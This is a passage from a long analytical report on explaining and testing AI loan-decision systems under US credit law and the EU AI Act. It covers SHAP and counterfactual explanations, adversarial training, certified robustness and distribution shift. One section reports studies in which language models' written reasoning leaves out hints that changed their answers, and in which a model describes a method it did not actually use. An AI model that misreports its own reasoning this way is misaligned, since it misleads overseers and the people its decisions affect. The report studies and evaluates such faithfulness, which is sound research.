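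In the United States, lenders have a more specific duty under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it. The responsible federal agency, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), explains in *Circular 2023-03* (2023) that a lender refusing credit must state the "principal reason(s)", which must be specific and accurately describe the factors it considered or scored. The CFPB's earlier *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) says that lenders using complex models must give specific reasons even if their algorithms prevent them from identifying those reasons accurately. A lender that cannot explain a model's refusals therefore cannot lawfully use it to refuse credit.

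The agency has since withdrawn both circulars. The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists the 2022 circular, and PYMNTS's *CFPB Halts Enforcement of 67 Guidance Documents Pending Review* lists the 2023 one among the 67 withdrawn documents. The withdrawal took effect on 12 May 2025 and is "not necessarily final", according to the SBA Office of Advocacy's *CFPB Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions*. The withdrawal removed the agency's interpretation but left the duty, which comes from the statute and the regulation.

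The CFPB then amended the regulation itself. *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*, by the law firm Cooley, lists three changes, all in force since 21 July 2026. None concerns refusal notices, but one eliminates the "effects test", under which a lender could be liable for using a neutral-looking factor that disadvantaged a protected group. An applicant who learns from an accurate notice that her postcode was the main reason for refusal now has less chance of challenging its use under Regulation B. Two non-profit organisations sued over the amendments on 29 October, according to *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026).

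*What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (Crosman, 2026) reports that, from 1 January 2027, banks in Colorado will have to disclose their use of AI in decisions that affect customers, show refused applicants all the data the AI used, and let them correct mistakes. That should help someone whose file contains another person's missed payments. But even when all the data are correct, the list won't show an applicant which items led to the refusal.

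Because the US duty is to give the principal reasons for a refusal, the choice of comparison population has direct legal consequences. For scoring systems, the official commentary on Regulation B has long accepted at least two choices. A lender may compare the refused applicant with all applicants, or only with those who scored at or slightly above the pass mark. As in the SHAP example, the two groups can yield different principal reasons for the same person, so two different notices can be equally accurate and lawful.

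### How experts have judged the methods

Few researchers have asked lawyers whether these explanations would satisfy the law. State, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues (2025) did so in *The explanation dialogues*, using a fictional bank. They trained a model on real German credit data, and it was right about 81.5% of the time. They explained its refusals with SHAP, DiCE and LORE, which produces "if-then" rules, and added a chart of the features that mattered most across all customers. Experts on the GDPR and automated decisions played the bank's legal consultants and judged the results. About thirty received invitations, nine returned valid questionnaires and six gave interviews.

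Most of the experts found the explanations hard to understand, incomplete and unsuitable for checking whether a refusal was lawful. They criticised the chart of overall importance most, because it contained nothing about the customer. One wrote that a user would need "additional training" to interpret it. Some found the individual SHAP explanations somewhat useful, while others thought they might mislead. A small majority thought DiCE would let a customer contest the decision, though not that it would let her check whether it was fair. One expert thought DiCE "great to make a customer happy", because it tells people how to improve their chances, but saw no way to use it to assess discrimination.

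That objection applies to all counterfactuals. If the lender tells an applicant that she would have received the loan with €14,000 less debt, she knows what to do next year. She still doesn't know whether the lender should have counted the debt as it did, which is what she would have to argue in a complaint. The Court of Justice viewed such information more favourably than some of the lawyers in the study did, but said only that a national court could find it sufficiently transparent and intelligible.

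Nine lawyers are too few to represent the legal profession, and only four of them saw LORE. State and her colleagues also assumed that the explanations were truthful, so the lawyers judged clarity and usefulness, not faithfulness. Still, the lawyers were specialists who received an introduction to the model and a written description of each method. If they struggled, refused customers would probably do worse with the same charts. The experts mostly wanted plain text alongside the graphics, and several suggested combining information on the whole system with reasons for the individual decision. A bank could provide both without a new explanation method.

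Sovrano and colleagues tried to score how well explanation methods meet the legal duty to explain. They collected 30 surveys covering more than 100 methods and concentrated on ten that can be applied to any type of model. A legal expert on the team then worked out which properties each part of the AI Act requires. They concluded that, under Article 86, an explanation of a single decision should name all the features that mattered and no others. It should also stay much the same for similar people, contain few features and, to some extent, resist manipulation.

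They rated every method from 1 to 5 on each property, divided by 5 and averaged the results within three categories, counting a partial legal requirement half as much as a full one. The overall score is the average of the three categories. For SHAP, the faithfulness ratings are 5 and 5, the robustness ratings 4 and 4, and the rating for using few features is 3, which gives (1.00 + 0.80 + 0.60) ÷ 3 = 0.80. The same calculation with their ratings gives these results for four of the methods under Article 86:

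| Method | Faithfulness | Robustness of the explanation | Few features | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Anchors (short "if-then" rules) | 0.70 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.68 |
| DiCE | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| LIME | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.40 |

The ranking is a useful summary of expert opinion, and it is probably right about why LIME is a poor choice for a refusal letter. But the decimals suggest more precision than the ratings can support. Sovrano and colleagues asked ChatGPT for first estimates, then revised them after reading the literature. They did not run the methods on a model. They changed every one of ChatGPT's scores, which shows both that they didn't simply accept the estimates and that the estimates were unreliable. The estimates may still have influenced the final ratings. No independent group has repeated the exercise.

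The researchers checked whether the ranking depended on the weights they had given to the legal requirements, and found that it hardly did, but they did not check the ratings in the same way. If SHAP's two faithfulness ratings dropped from 5 to 3, its overall score would be 0.67 and Anchors would rank first. Such a drop is plausible, because the top rating applies to exact Shapley values and, as the researchers acknowledge, the usual approximations can be less faithful. The scale also inflates scores, because the lowest rating is 1 and a method that showed none of the required properties would still score 0.20.

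The criteria also don't include the choice of comparison population. SHAP could get the top score for faithfulness and still name debt in one letter and income in another, depending on the population chosen. Sovrano and colleagues describe their scores as a guide to promising methods, not proof of compliance, and plan to test them on real systems.

### How to tell whether an explanation is faithful

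A convincing explanation may have little to do with the model. Julius Adebayo and colleagues showed this in 2018 with saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly led a model to its answer. They replaced the model's learned numbers with random ones, layer by layer, until it could no longer recognise anything. A faithful map should then change completely. Some did, but maps from two popular methods, Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, kept highlighting much the same outlines. Those maps mostly reflected the edges in the picture, and people had found them persuasive because edges trace the shapes of objects.

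This sanity check can catch a bad method, but an explanation that responds to the model might still misstate its reasons. Comparing several methods may not help, since in 2022 Satyapriya Krishna and colleagues found that leading methods often disagreed on which features mattered most and in which direction. Data scientists in the study tended to resolve these conflicts with rules of thumb, such as choosing the method they knew best. People usually can't check which method is right because they don't know the model's real reasons. A bank could train a test model with a planted rule, such as a penalty for one postcode, and check whether each method finds it, although the real model might be harder to explain.

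### When a language model states its own reasons

A large language model seems to offer a way around this difficulty because it can read an application and write out its reasoning, called a chain of thought, before it gives an answer. The text is fluent and specific enough that a bank could paste it into a refusal letter. People can test whether the text reflects what determined the answer.

Researchers usually test a model's written reasoning by adding a hint to the input and checking whether the reasoning mentions it. For example, they might run a model on a loan file with and without a note saying that a colleague expects a refusal. If the note changes the decision but the written reasoning mentions only debt and income, the reasoning has left out something that mattered. *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026) reports that Miles Turpin and colleagues found this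 pattern in 2023. They could change models' answers by suggesting a wrong option or reordering the choices, without any corresponding change in the stated reasons.

In the same year Tamera Lanham and colleagues tested the reasoning text itself, in four ways:

- They cut it short and asked for an answer early. If the answer stays the same, the model may not have needed the rest.
- They inserted a mistake. If the model relies on its written reasoning, the mistake should affect the answer.
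- They paraphrased it. The answer should survive, unless it depended on the exact wording.
- They replaced it with meaningless filler. If the answer still doesn't change, the content of the reasoning made no difference.

Their results varied considerably between models and tasks. In the original study, reasoning became less faithful on most tasks as models grew. Of two later papers that summarise the effect of model size, *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) agrees, describing unfaithfulness as a problem especially for larger models, while *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* describes larger models as generally more faithful.

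Developers train newer models to reason at length, and this has helped somewhat. In 2025, James Chua and Owain Evans compared three of these reasoning models with ordinary language models and found them substantially more faithful. But *Lie to Me* (2026) points out that they used only one set of exam questions and one type of hint, which exploits a model's tendency to agree with the user. Yanda Chen and colleagues tried other hints in 2025 and found that the rate at which reasoning models disclosed using them was often below 20%. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) cites this result as part of the extensive evidence of unfaithful reasoning.

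How faithfully a model's written steps reflect its reasoning seems to depend heavily on whether the model needs them to do the task. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* cites two 2025 studies in which reasoning tended to be faithful when a model could not do the task without it. It also cites a 2026 study in which models kept writing long after they had settled on an answer, which its researchers call "performative". The experiments in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* insert errors into the reasoning to test whether they affect what follows. The harder the task, the more likely the written steps are to affect the answer.

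A model's written reasoning may be a poor basis for refusal letters, because a current model can easily make a judgement from twenty familiar facts and may not need the reasoning at all. The reasoning might be more reliable in a complicated fraud investigation, where the model has to combine many documents and keep track of what it has found. Even then, it can omit something important. A prompt in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) distinguishes between giving a reason that played no part in the decision and leaving out one that did. Both could breach a duty to describe what a company "actually applied", but an applicant is much less likely to notice an omission.

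Researchers can also examine a model's internal calculations. In 2025 Jack Lindsey and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic traced how one of its models, Claude 3.5 Haiku, added 36 and 59. One part of the network estimated the sum while another worked out its last digit. But when they asked the model how it had done the sum, its reply described the method taught in school, carrying the one. They could also alter the internal steps they had identified and check that the answer changed as predicted, which tests an explanation better than asking whether it sounds right.

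At that time the technique gave satisfactory insight into only about a quarter of the prompts the team tried, and even for those it captured only part of the model's calculation. An expert needed hours to interpret the calculation for a prompt of a few dozen words. That is practical for investigating a suspected fault, such as whether a model infers ethnicity from names, but not for writing thousands of refusal letters. The technique also requires access to the model's internals, which a bank doesn't have if it rents the model from another company.

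### Would it be better to use simpler models?

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argued in 2019 that organisations should stop explaining opaque models in high-stakes decisions and use interpretable ones instead. She reasoned that a post-hoc explanation that matched the original model perfectly would be equivalent to it, making the original unnecessary. Explanations must therefore be wrong in some cases. If explanations are right for 90% of applicants, one in ten applicants receives a false account of the decision, and nobody knows which applicants those are.

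Rudin also disputed the belief that interpretable models are necessarily less accurate. When data has meaningful columns, as credit histories do, careful work often produces a simple model that performs about as well as a complicated one. In 2018 the credit-scoring company FICO asked teams in a contest to build an opaque model of home-equity lending and explain it. Her team instead submitted an interpretable model of comparable accuracy. That is one dataset, and a large bank with richer data might lose more accuracy. But the bank can build both models to measure the loss, and should have to show that the loss is substantial before it relies on estimated reasons.

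Leonelli (2026), in *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation*, accepts Rudin's criticism of post-hoc methods but argues that interpretable models are no longer an option in many fields, because nobody can replace a large language model with a decision tree. This is right about work such as reading letters, medical notes or legal submissions, but the argument is much weaker for credit scoring, where most of the information is already in a table and lenders used scorecards for decades.

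For systems that have to read text, Leonelli proposes dividing the work between a language model and a Bayesian network, a diagram of how facts affect each other's probabilities. In a benefits office, the language model would extract facts such as employment and income from a claimant's documents, and the network would then assess eligibility. Experts would specify the network beforehand, so a claimant could point to the exact link she disputed. Leonelli acknowledges that translating ordinary language into the network's categories is difficult. If the language model records a claimant on unpaid leave as employed, the network's assessment will rest on a false fact, even if its calculations are sound. The proposal includes a worked scenario but no results yet from a real office.

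Leonelli also claims that post-hoc explanations cannot support a genuine challenge, because the applicant would be disputing an approximation of the model rather than the model itself. This goes too far, because if SHAP attributes a refusal to missed payments that never happened, the applicant can have her record corrected and apply again, even if SHAP's estimate of their weight was wrong. He is right, however, that an approximation is poor evidence of whether the model's reasoning was defensible. Post-hoc methods can also be valuable to engineers looking for faults, who can test a false lead and discard it, whereas an applicant usually gets only one letter and has to rely on it.

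Simple models don't solve every problem either. State and colleagues observe that formally interpretable systems can still be too complex for lay people, who would still need an explanation. Companies may also not want to publish a scorecard that competitors could copy or applicants could exploit. Under the 2025 ruling, though, they would have to show it to a court or supervisory authority if it was needed to explain a decision.

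Even with a scorecard, the main reason depends on whom the applicant is compared with. Suppose the scorecard deducts 40 points for her debt and 30 for her income. Recent borrowers lose an average of 5 points for debt and 10 for income, so she is 35 points worse on debt and 20 worse on income. People seeking consolidation loans lose an average of 35 for debt and 5 for income, so compared with them she is 5 points worse on debt and 25 worse on income. The main reason changes from debt to income, as it did with SHAP. With a scorecard, however, a supervisor can redo both sums on paper and ask the lender why it chose one comparison over the other.

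## Can tests show that a system is robust enough?

Article 15 of the AI Act will also require the provider of the loan model to show that the model is robust. No test measures robustness in general. Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Vagueness*, argue that anyone who claims robustness must specify which aspect of performance must stay stable ("robustness of what") and under which changes ("robustness to what"). A test can then show how far performance falls, but whether the fall is small enough is a separate decision that depends on whom the extra errors harm and how badly.

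### Which performance, and under which changes?

Suppose the provider runs the loan model on the records of 1,000 people who borrowed in a normal year, 60 of whom defaulted. The model would have refused 80 of the 1,000, including 40 of the defaulters. The provider then runs it on the records of 1,000 people who borrowed shortly before a recession, 120 of whom defaulted. This time the model would have refused 100, including 60 of the defaulters.

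| Measure | Normal year | Recession |
|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions | 94.0% | 90.0% |
| Defaulters whom the model refuses | 66.7% (40 of 60) | 50.0% (60 of 120) |
| Reliable borrowers whom the model refuses | 4.3% (40 of 940) | 4.5% (40 of 880) |

Accuracy falls by only four points, but the number of defaulters the model would have approved triples, from 20 to 60. Almost nothing changes for people who would repay. The provider could therefore describe the same model as stable or fragile, depending on which row it chose to report. Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025) also observe, in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, that measured robustness depends on the metric.

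Tamponi and colleagues recommend choosing the metric according to which errors matter most. A video filter for children should let through as little harmful material as possible, even if it also blocks some harmless videos. A shop that uses AI to detect theft may accept false alarms if the system catches most thieves. A bank will care about missed defaulters, so if it designs the test alone, it might omit the last row of the table, which matters most to applicants.

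The changes need the same precision. Three that could affect the loan model call for quite different tests:

- **An economic downturn.** People with the same income and debt become more likely to default. Engineers need records from a past recession or a simulation of one.
- **Missing data.** A credit agency's data feed might fail and leave the debt field blank. Engineers can delete that field from existing records and compare the decisions. They should copy the pattern of real gaps, since people with irregular work may have more of them than others.
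- **Gaming.** Applicants might alter their answers in ways that improve their scores without making them any likelier to repay, such as splitting one debt between two accounts. The average effect of such edits matters less than the largest, because applicants will copy whatever works.

### Calculating the worst case

Researchers have studied the worst case mainly in image recognition. Let x be an input, such as a picture or a loan application, and y the correct answer. The model's adjustable numbers are θ, and the loss L(θ, x, y) is a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse. If S is the set of changes that an attacker may make, the worst-case loss is:

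$$\max_{\delta\in S} L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)$$

For pictures, S usually limits how much each colour value can change. Colour values run from 0 to 255, and a common limit is 8, a change people barely notice. For loan applications, someone would have to list the edits an applicant could make without affecting the chance of repayment.

Adversarial training uses the worst-case loss as its target. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote it as a problem with two layers:

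$$\min_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Bigl[\max_{\delta\in S} L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)\Bigr]$$

The inner part finds the most damaging allowed change to each example. The outer part adjusts the model to minimize the average (𝔼) of the resulting losses. If training brought the inner maximum close to zero for every input, no change in S would fool the model.

Nobody can calculate that maximum exactly for a large network, so engineers search for it step by step. Mądry and colleagues repeated the search from up to 100,000 random starting points and kept finding similar losses. They conjectured that no other method using the same kind of information would do much better. Their model classified 46% of test pictures correctly under the strongest attacks they tried.

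Finding a damaging change proves that the model is vulnerable, but a search can miss changes that a better one might find. Accuracy under attack is therefore an upper limit on the model's true robustness.

### What a certificate guarantees

Some methods provide a lower limit instead, by proving that no change within a certain distance can alter the model's answer. The best known for large networks is randomised smoothing, for which Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved an exact guarantee. Engineers make many copies of an input, add random noise to each, run the model on all of them and take the most common answer. If that answer wins by a wide margin, a small change to the input can't overturn it. The certified radius, the distance within which the answer can't change, is:

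$$R=\frac{s}{2}\bigl(F(p_A)-F(p_B)\bigr)$$

Here s is the noise level, p_A is the probability of the most common answer among noisy copies, and p_B is the probability of the runner-up. F is the inverse of the normal distribution function, which converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. With s = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, F gives 1.28 and −1.28, so R = 0.25 × 2.56, or about 0.64.

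The proof assumes the worst about the original model. Changing the input moves the whole cloud of noisy copies. In the worst case, all the inputs that get other answers lie in the direction of the move, so the cloud reaches them as quickly as possible. R is the distance at which the two answers would tie. Cohen and colleagues also proved that nobody can certify a larger radius from these probabilities alone.

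To apply this to loans, engineers could scale each fact so that one unit is one standard deviation among applicants, say €12,000 of income or €10,000 of debt. Suppose the model approves an applicant in 90% of noisy copies. If only her income changes, by €6,000, she moves 0.5 units and the approval is certain to stand. If her debt also changes by €5,000, she moves √(0.5² + 0.5²) = 0.71 units, which is beyond the certified radius, so the approval might still stand but is not guaranteed.

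The guarantee has several limits. It applies only to the smoothed model, so the bank would have to use that model instead of the original. Engineers estimate the probabilities from a sample, so the guarantee holds only with high probability. It also doesn't ensure that decisions are correct. If the smoothed model wrongly approves someone, the certificate guarantees that it will keep doing so after small changes. Sometimes the answer should change, because an applicant whose debt really has grown by €6,000 may no longer be able to afford the loan.

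The certified distances are also small. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, Cohen and colleagues could certify correct answers for 49% of pictures at a radius of 0.5, 37% at 1.0 and 12% at 3.0. A radius of 1.0 covers changing one pixel by the full 255 levels or 1,000 pixels by 8 levels each. Adding more noise gives larger radii but obscures the picture, so accuracy on unaltered photographs fell from 67% for the model used at a radius of 0.5 to 44% for the one used at 3.0.

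For the loan model, the choice of distance is probably a bigger problem. Splitting a debt between two accounts doesn't change what the applicant owes, but it doubles the number of accounts and could take her outside the radius. Postcodes have no natural distance. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification (2022)* notes that the standard form of smoothing certifies only ball-shaped regions, and that researchers have extended it to other shapes. No shape would help in a recession, however, because a recession changes how likely someone with the same form is to repay.

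### How robust are current models?

RobustBench, a public leaderboard, tests image classifiers with a standard set of four attacks and records any stronger result that researchers find later. The table adds one ImageNet model that Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) used in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 contain small pictures in 10 and 100 categories. Attackers may change each colour value by up to 8 levels in these two datasets and by up to 4 in ImageNet.

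| Model | Correct on ordinary pictures | Correct under attack | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ordinary training | 94.8% | 0% | RobustBench |
| CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues | 87.1% | 44.0% | RobustBench |
| CIFAR-10, top of the leaderboard (2024) | 93.7% | 73.7% | RobustBench |
| CIFAR-100, top of the leaderboard (2023) | 75.2% | 42.7% | RobustBench |
| ImageNet, Swin-L | 79.7% | 62.3% | Reznik and colleagues |

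Adversarial training clearly works. Under attack, an ordinary model misclassifies every picture, while the best robust model still classifies nearly three quarters correctly. But that model learned from 300 million extra synthetic pictures, and an attacker can still make it fail on about one in five of the pictures it would otherwise get right. Most companies have far less data, and few problems are as simple as sorting small pictures into ten categories.

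The robustness of one older model on the leaderboard is known to within half a percentage point. It gets 32.6% of CIFAR-10 pictures right under attack, which sets the upper limit, and its developers proved a lower limit of 32.2%. But it recognises only 44.7% of ordinary pictures, which is too few for it to be useful.

Making a model more robust usually lowers its accuracy on unaltered inputs, and researchers rarely report by how much. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 adversarially trained models with ordinary ones. On ImageNet, the robust models were on average 8.5 percentage points less accurate on unaltered images than ordinary models of the same design. The size of the loss depends on which ordinary model is used for comparison. The top robust model on CIFAR-10 is only 1.1 points behind the ordinary model listed on RobustBench, but nearly 6 points behind the best ordinary model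 Bunzel found. Bunzel points out that a company might accept a 2-point loss in exchange for protection against attacks but reject a 10-point loss.

Larger models aren't automatically safer, though size seems to make defences more effective. *Dithering Defense (2026)* tested three sizes of DINOv2, a general-purpose vision model, on finding pictures of the same building. With no defence, precision fell below 1.6% under every attack, whether the model had 21 million or 300 million adjustable numbers. The paper's proposed defence worked better on the larger versions, which is consistent with Mądry and colleagues' finding that adversarial training needs large networks.

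A good score also applies only to the kind of change tested. *Auto-ART (2026)* reports an average gap of 23.5 points when ten leaderboard models faced attacks under several measures of distance. Random changes differ even more from deliberate ones. In *PRBench (2025)*, an ordinarily trained image model scored 0% against worst-case attacks but between 72% and 97% on measures of robustness to random changes. A bank could therefore find that its model handles typing errors well and learn almost nothing about how it handles deliberate manipulation.

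Reznik and colleagues asked whether robust models also classify pictures as people do. They generated 1,008 pictures on which pairs of robust models confidently disagreed, then asked 60 people to choose between the two models' answers. Each model matched people's choices about half the time, largely because of the design. When two models disagree on every picture and people must choose one of their answers, the two models' scores average exactly 50%. A more informative result is that 17 other robust models, not used to generate the pictures, agreed with a given person 67% of the time, whereas people agreed with each other 81% of the time. The pictures were deliberately odd, so the gap would probably be smaller on ordinary photographs, but a model can evidently resist small changes without having learned the same categories as people.

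### Testing under distribution shift

Engineers test for distribution shift by evaluating the model on data from a different place, time or population. In one study that Tamponi and colleagues discuss, researchers trained a model to detect signs of tuberculosis on chest X-rays from a hospital in Shenzhen. They tested it on other X-rays from the same hospital and then on American ones, and compared how well it separated people with and without the signs. Public benchmarks such as WILDS do this for a range of tasks.

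The provider of the loan model could train it on borrowers from before 2008 and test it on those who faced the financial crisis, or leave one region out of the training data and test on that. Such tests use real outcomes, so they don't depend on anyone's definition of distance. But the next recession may not resemble the last. During the pandemic, many governments let borrowers postpone payments, so a model that performed well then might fail in a downturn without such help. The bank also knows the outcomes only of people it lent to, so it can't tell whether the model would have been wrong about those it refused.

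Some of this uncertainty will remain until the model is in use, when the bank can watch for changes in applications and in defaults. Changes in applications appear first, but defaults are better evidence. Defaults may take a year or more to appear, and by then the bank will have made thousands more decisions with the model.

Robustness to distribution shift is harder to test in AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) recounts how Anthropic let its model Claude run a vending machine in the company's office in 2025. The agent lost money at first, but months later, with better models and a second agent acting as chief executive, it performed much better in that office. At the *Wall Street Journal*'s headquarters, however, the same system lost over $1,000, gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish.

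This was one informal trial with models that developers have since replaced, so it doesn't show how reliable today's agents are. But it illustrates why success in a developer's own office is poor evidence of success elsewhere. The machine and the task were much the same, but the customers behaved differently, and no one had a way to measure how much the two groups of customers differed.

Gardhouse and colleagues conclude that the AI Act's concepts of accuracy, consistency and robustness fit agents poorly, though robustness comes closest to the real concern. Engineers can compare a loan model's prediction with what the borrower later did, but an agent might take hundreds of actions, many of them reasonable alone, and each one affects the situation it faces next. Testers would have to decide what counts as a failure and vary the agent's surroundings as well as its instructions. Many agents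 also fall outside Article 15, because the Act doesn't classify them as high-risk.

### Why a passed test can be weak evidence

A test against random changes can support a fairly strong conclusion. If engineers introduce typing errors into 1,000 randomly chosen applications and no decision changes, they can be 95% confident that fewer than about 0.3% of such errors would change a decision. This reasoning fails when someone is looking for the exceptions, because an applicant who gains from a flaw needs to find only one flaw and can then tell others about it.

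Attackers can also study a defence before they choose a method, while testers often run a standard set of attacks that the defence's designers knew in advance. Four defences at the bottom of the RobustBench leaderboard, published in 2019 and 2020, keep between 0% and 1.4% accuracy under its attacks. Two of them appeared at leading conferences. Some defences only hide the signal that attackers commonly follow when they search for damaging inputs. The search then fails, but the inputs still exist, and an attacker who searches differently will find them. *Auto-ART* checks for this problem automatically and caught 11 of 12 known cases.

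Even the leaderboard's own attacks can be too weak. One model scored 71.3% against those attacks, but only 64.2% after researchers added an attack they had developed on a different model.

The same caution applies to language models. Suppose testers find that attacks on a chatbot succeed 2% of the time. If they tried only standard attacks, the rate may be low mostly because they did little to adapt their attacks to the chatbot. Even if each attempt did have an independent 2% chance of success, someone who made 50 attempts would have a 64% chance of succeeding at least once.

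Testing against attacks is still useful. A failed test is strong evidence of a problem, and some defences survive years of attempts to break them: RobustBench records 44% for Mądry and colleagues' method, close to the 46% they reported. But how much a pass shows depends on how hard the testers tried to break the system. To judge a result, a supervisor would need to know who did the testing, how much time they had, whether they knew how the defence worked and whether they tried attacks designed specifically for it.

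### What Article 15 leaves open

*From Legal Text to AI-specific Risk Sources (2026)* divides Article 15 into eight requirements. Six concern risks specific to AI, such as lack of robustness, tampered training data and feedback loops. Tamponi and colleagues point out that Article 15 sets no metric or threshold. The provider of the loan model could therefore pick any row of the recession table and decide for itself whether a drop from 66.7% to 50% is too much.

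Nolte and colleagues examined the wording as lawyers and computer scientists, and found problems that a threshold alone would not solve. One is the tension between an "appropriate" level of robustness and systems "as resilient as possible", which matters when robustness reduces accuracy. If the standard is "appropriate", a provider may stop when further adversarial training would do more harm than good, but if it is "as resilient as possible", the provider would have to continue, even though the same article requires appropriate accuracy. The first reading is more sensible, but a provider can't be sure that a court would adopt it.

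Nolte and colleagues also found that computer scientists use "robustness" for both unintentional problems and deliberate attacks, while the Act uses it only for unintentional problems and puts deliberate attacks under cybersecurity. An engineer who reports strong "robustness" against adversarial examples may therefore have addressed the Act's cybersecurity duty but not its robustness duty.

Gaming doesn't fit neatly into this division. Article 15's cybersecurity duty covers attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to exploit a system's weaknesses. An applicant who splits her debt is manipulating the model, but the bank invited her to apply and everything on her form is true. If this is not an attack, the provider might have to treat it as an ordinary inconsistency under the robustness duty, though a careful provider will test for it in either case.

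Another difficulty is that the Act regulates systems, while most of the tests above measure models, and a system can be more or less robust than its model. If a model accepts whatever income applicants enter, false entries can easily distort its results, but the bank's whole system may still be robust if staff check every payslip. A very stable model will give bad results if the software around it confuses monthly with annual income. Even a benchmark as large as RobustBench would not measure the effect of the payslip checks or the software error, so the provider also has to test the complete process, including what loan officers do when the model is wrong.

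The system also includes its feedback loops. If the model refuses nearly everyone in one district, the bank collects no evidence that people there would have repaid, and a model that learns from the bank's later records will repeat the mistake. Nolte and colleagues connect the Act's duty on such loops with research on distribution shift, because a model's decisions can change the data it receives later.

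They also note that the Act doesn't require general-purpose models to be robust. A provider that builds a credit system on a language model has to show that the system is robust, but the model's developer doesn't have to give the provider equivalent evidence. The provider would have to run its own tests on a model that it can't inspect and that the developer may update.

*Towards Assuring EU AI Act Compliance and Adversarial Robustness of LLMs (2024)* lists the duty to describe robustness and its limitations in the instructions for use. This duty is useful even without a threshold. If the provider wrote that it had tested the loan model only with typing errors, the bank would at least know not to rely on it in a recession. The bank would learn nothing from a vague sentence about extensive testing, and the Act does not define how specific the information must be.

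### General or sector-specific standards?

The main international standards on robustness, the ISO/IEC 24029 series, cover only neural networks. According to *AI Safety Assurance for Automated Vehicles (2025)*, Part 1 (an overview) dates from 2021 and Part 2 (on formal methods) from 2023. Part 1 distinguishes three ways of assessing robustness. Statistical methods measure how much performance drops, formal methods prove that under certain assumptions it can't drop, and empirical methods rely on trials and expert judgement. As of 2025, a third part was to cover adversarial robustness and distribution shift.

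These standards don't address decision trees or scorecards, which many lenders use and which a recession can make inaccurate. According to Tamponi and colleagues, Part 1 defines robustness as maintaining performance "under any circumstances", which no system could do. *A Survey of Neural Network Robustness Assessment in Image Recognition (2024)* adds that, in practice, the definition mainly concerns changes in input data. The planned European robustness standard could be broader and more specific.

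The Commission's research centre has recommended a small number of general standards for all AI systems, with sector-specific ones only where strictly necessary. A small set would be quicker to write and easier to maintain. Companies that sell to several industries would have one set of rules, and supervisors could compare results. The centre also wants the general standards to be clear and prescriptive enough to apply to particular uses. Tamponi and colleagues consider this combination hardly feasible, and fear that very general standards would lead to superficial compliance.

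They support their view with two medical systems that use neural networks to detect disease in images. The main risk for the tuberculosis model is that patients in another country differ from those in the training data. The other system detects kidney cancer in tissue samples, and its developers worried about deliberate manipulation, so they tested it with six attacks, each at three strengths. Neither team could have learned which tests to run from a general instruction to "test robustness".

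The example is persuasive, but it also weakens the case for standards by sector. If two medical image classifiers need such different tests, a single standard for healthcare might also be too general. Europe could then need hundreds of narrower standards, and the standards committee has already missed two deadlines while working on a much shorter list.

Tamponi and colleagues propose a layered approach instead. General standards would set the terms and principles, and sector standards would list the changes that matter in each field. A public repository would collect test methods and benchmarks, and providers could add to it as the technology develops. This would avoid some of the delay, but the repository would need independent reviewers because providers have an interest in recommending tests that their products pass.

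The general standard could set what every provider must report: the performance measure, the change, its size, the result and how hard the testers tried. Sector authorities could decide which changes are compulsory and how much loss of performance is acceptable. In lending, this would be fairly easy for recessions, because banking supervisors already publish common recession scenarios to check whether banks hold enough capital, and could require lenders to run their credit models on them. A fixed list of tests would work less well for applicants gaming the model, since providers could train their models to pass the tests while applicants moved on to other edits.

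## Do explainability and robustness help or hinder each other?

Most ethics frameworks list explainability and robustness as separate goals, and the provider of the loan model might give each to a different team, even though both teams would be changing the same model. Training the model to resist altered applications can make its decisions easier or harder to explain, and a model designed to be easy to explain may be more or less robust. In image recognition, explainability and robustness often improve together. There is less evidence for other kinds of data, and it is less encouraging. Improving either property can also reduce accuracy, fairness or privacy.

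### Why robust image models have clearer saliency maps

The simplest saliency map shows how strongly a model's score for its chosen answer would respond to a slight change in each pixel, which is the gradient of the score with respect to the picture. For an ordinary image model, the map usually looks like random speckle. In 2019 Dimitris Tsipras and colleagues noticed that shapes from the picture appeared in the map after adversarial training, which they called an "unexpected benefit" of robustness.

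Etmann, Lunz and colleagues (2019), in *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability*, offered an explanation that begins with a linear classifier. This multiplies each pixel's brightness by a weight and adds up the results, then gives one answer if the total is positive and another if it is negative. Let x be the picture, z the weights and ⟨x, z⟩ the total. Two quantities matter:

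- **Robustness** is the distance to the decision boundary, meaning the length of the smallest change to the picture that flips the answer.
- **Alignment** is the size of ⟨x, g⟩ divided by the length of g, where g is the saliency map. For a given picture, it is largest when the map has the same pattern as the picture.

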